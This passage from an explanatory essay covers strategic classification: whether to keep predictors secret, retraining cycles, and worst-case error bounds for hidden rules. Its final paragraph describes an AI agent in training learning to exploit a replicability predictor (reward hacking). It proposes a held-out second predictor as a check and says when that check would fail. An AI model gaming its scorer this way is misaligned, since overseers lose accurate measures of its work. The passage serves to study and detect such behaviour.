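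Björkegren and colleagues describe keeping a rule secret and retraining it periodically as the usual approach in industry. In their simulations, this approach could perform poorly and stabilize slowly or never. With replicability predictions, a cycle might arise if authors shortened their papers to get higher scores. The retrained model would give length no weight, so authors would return to their natural length. Length would then be informative again, and the next model would use it.

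### Keeping the predictor hidden

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that secrecy leads people to try to work out the rule. Secrecy can even make a classifier less accurate. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied people who know only past versions of a rule and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each version counts γ times as much as the one after it. They proved that in the worst case the decision-maker makes up to 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. Part of the reason is that people who know they can't pass have no reason to change their features, whereas under a hidden rule they may make pointless changes that mislead the decision-maker. These are worst-case results for deterministic methods, and secrecy may do less harm in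 practice.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) proposes a compromise in which users learn only a set of possible rules, for example a range for each weight. The decision-maker chooses the rule and the set together so that users, unsure of the exact rule, respond in ways that keep the predictions accurate.

None of this hides much from an agent that sees thousands of scores in training. But a developer can keep a second predictor out of training and use it only to check the results. If the training score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the second predictor's score stays at 0.5, the agent has probably learned to exploit the first predictor. This check is also untested, and it would work poorly if both predictors had learned from the same few hundred replications, because they would probably rely on the same movable cues.
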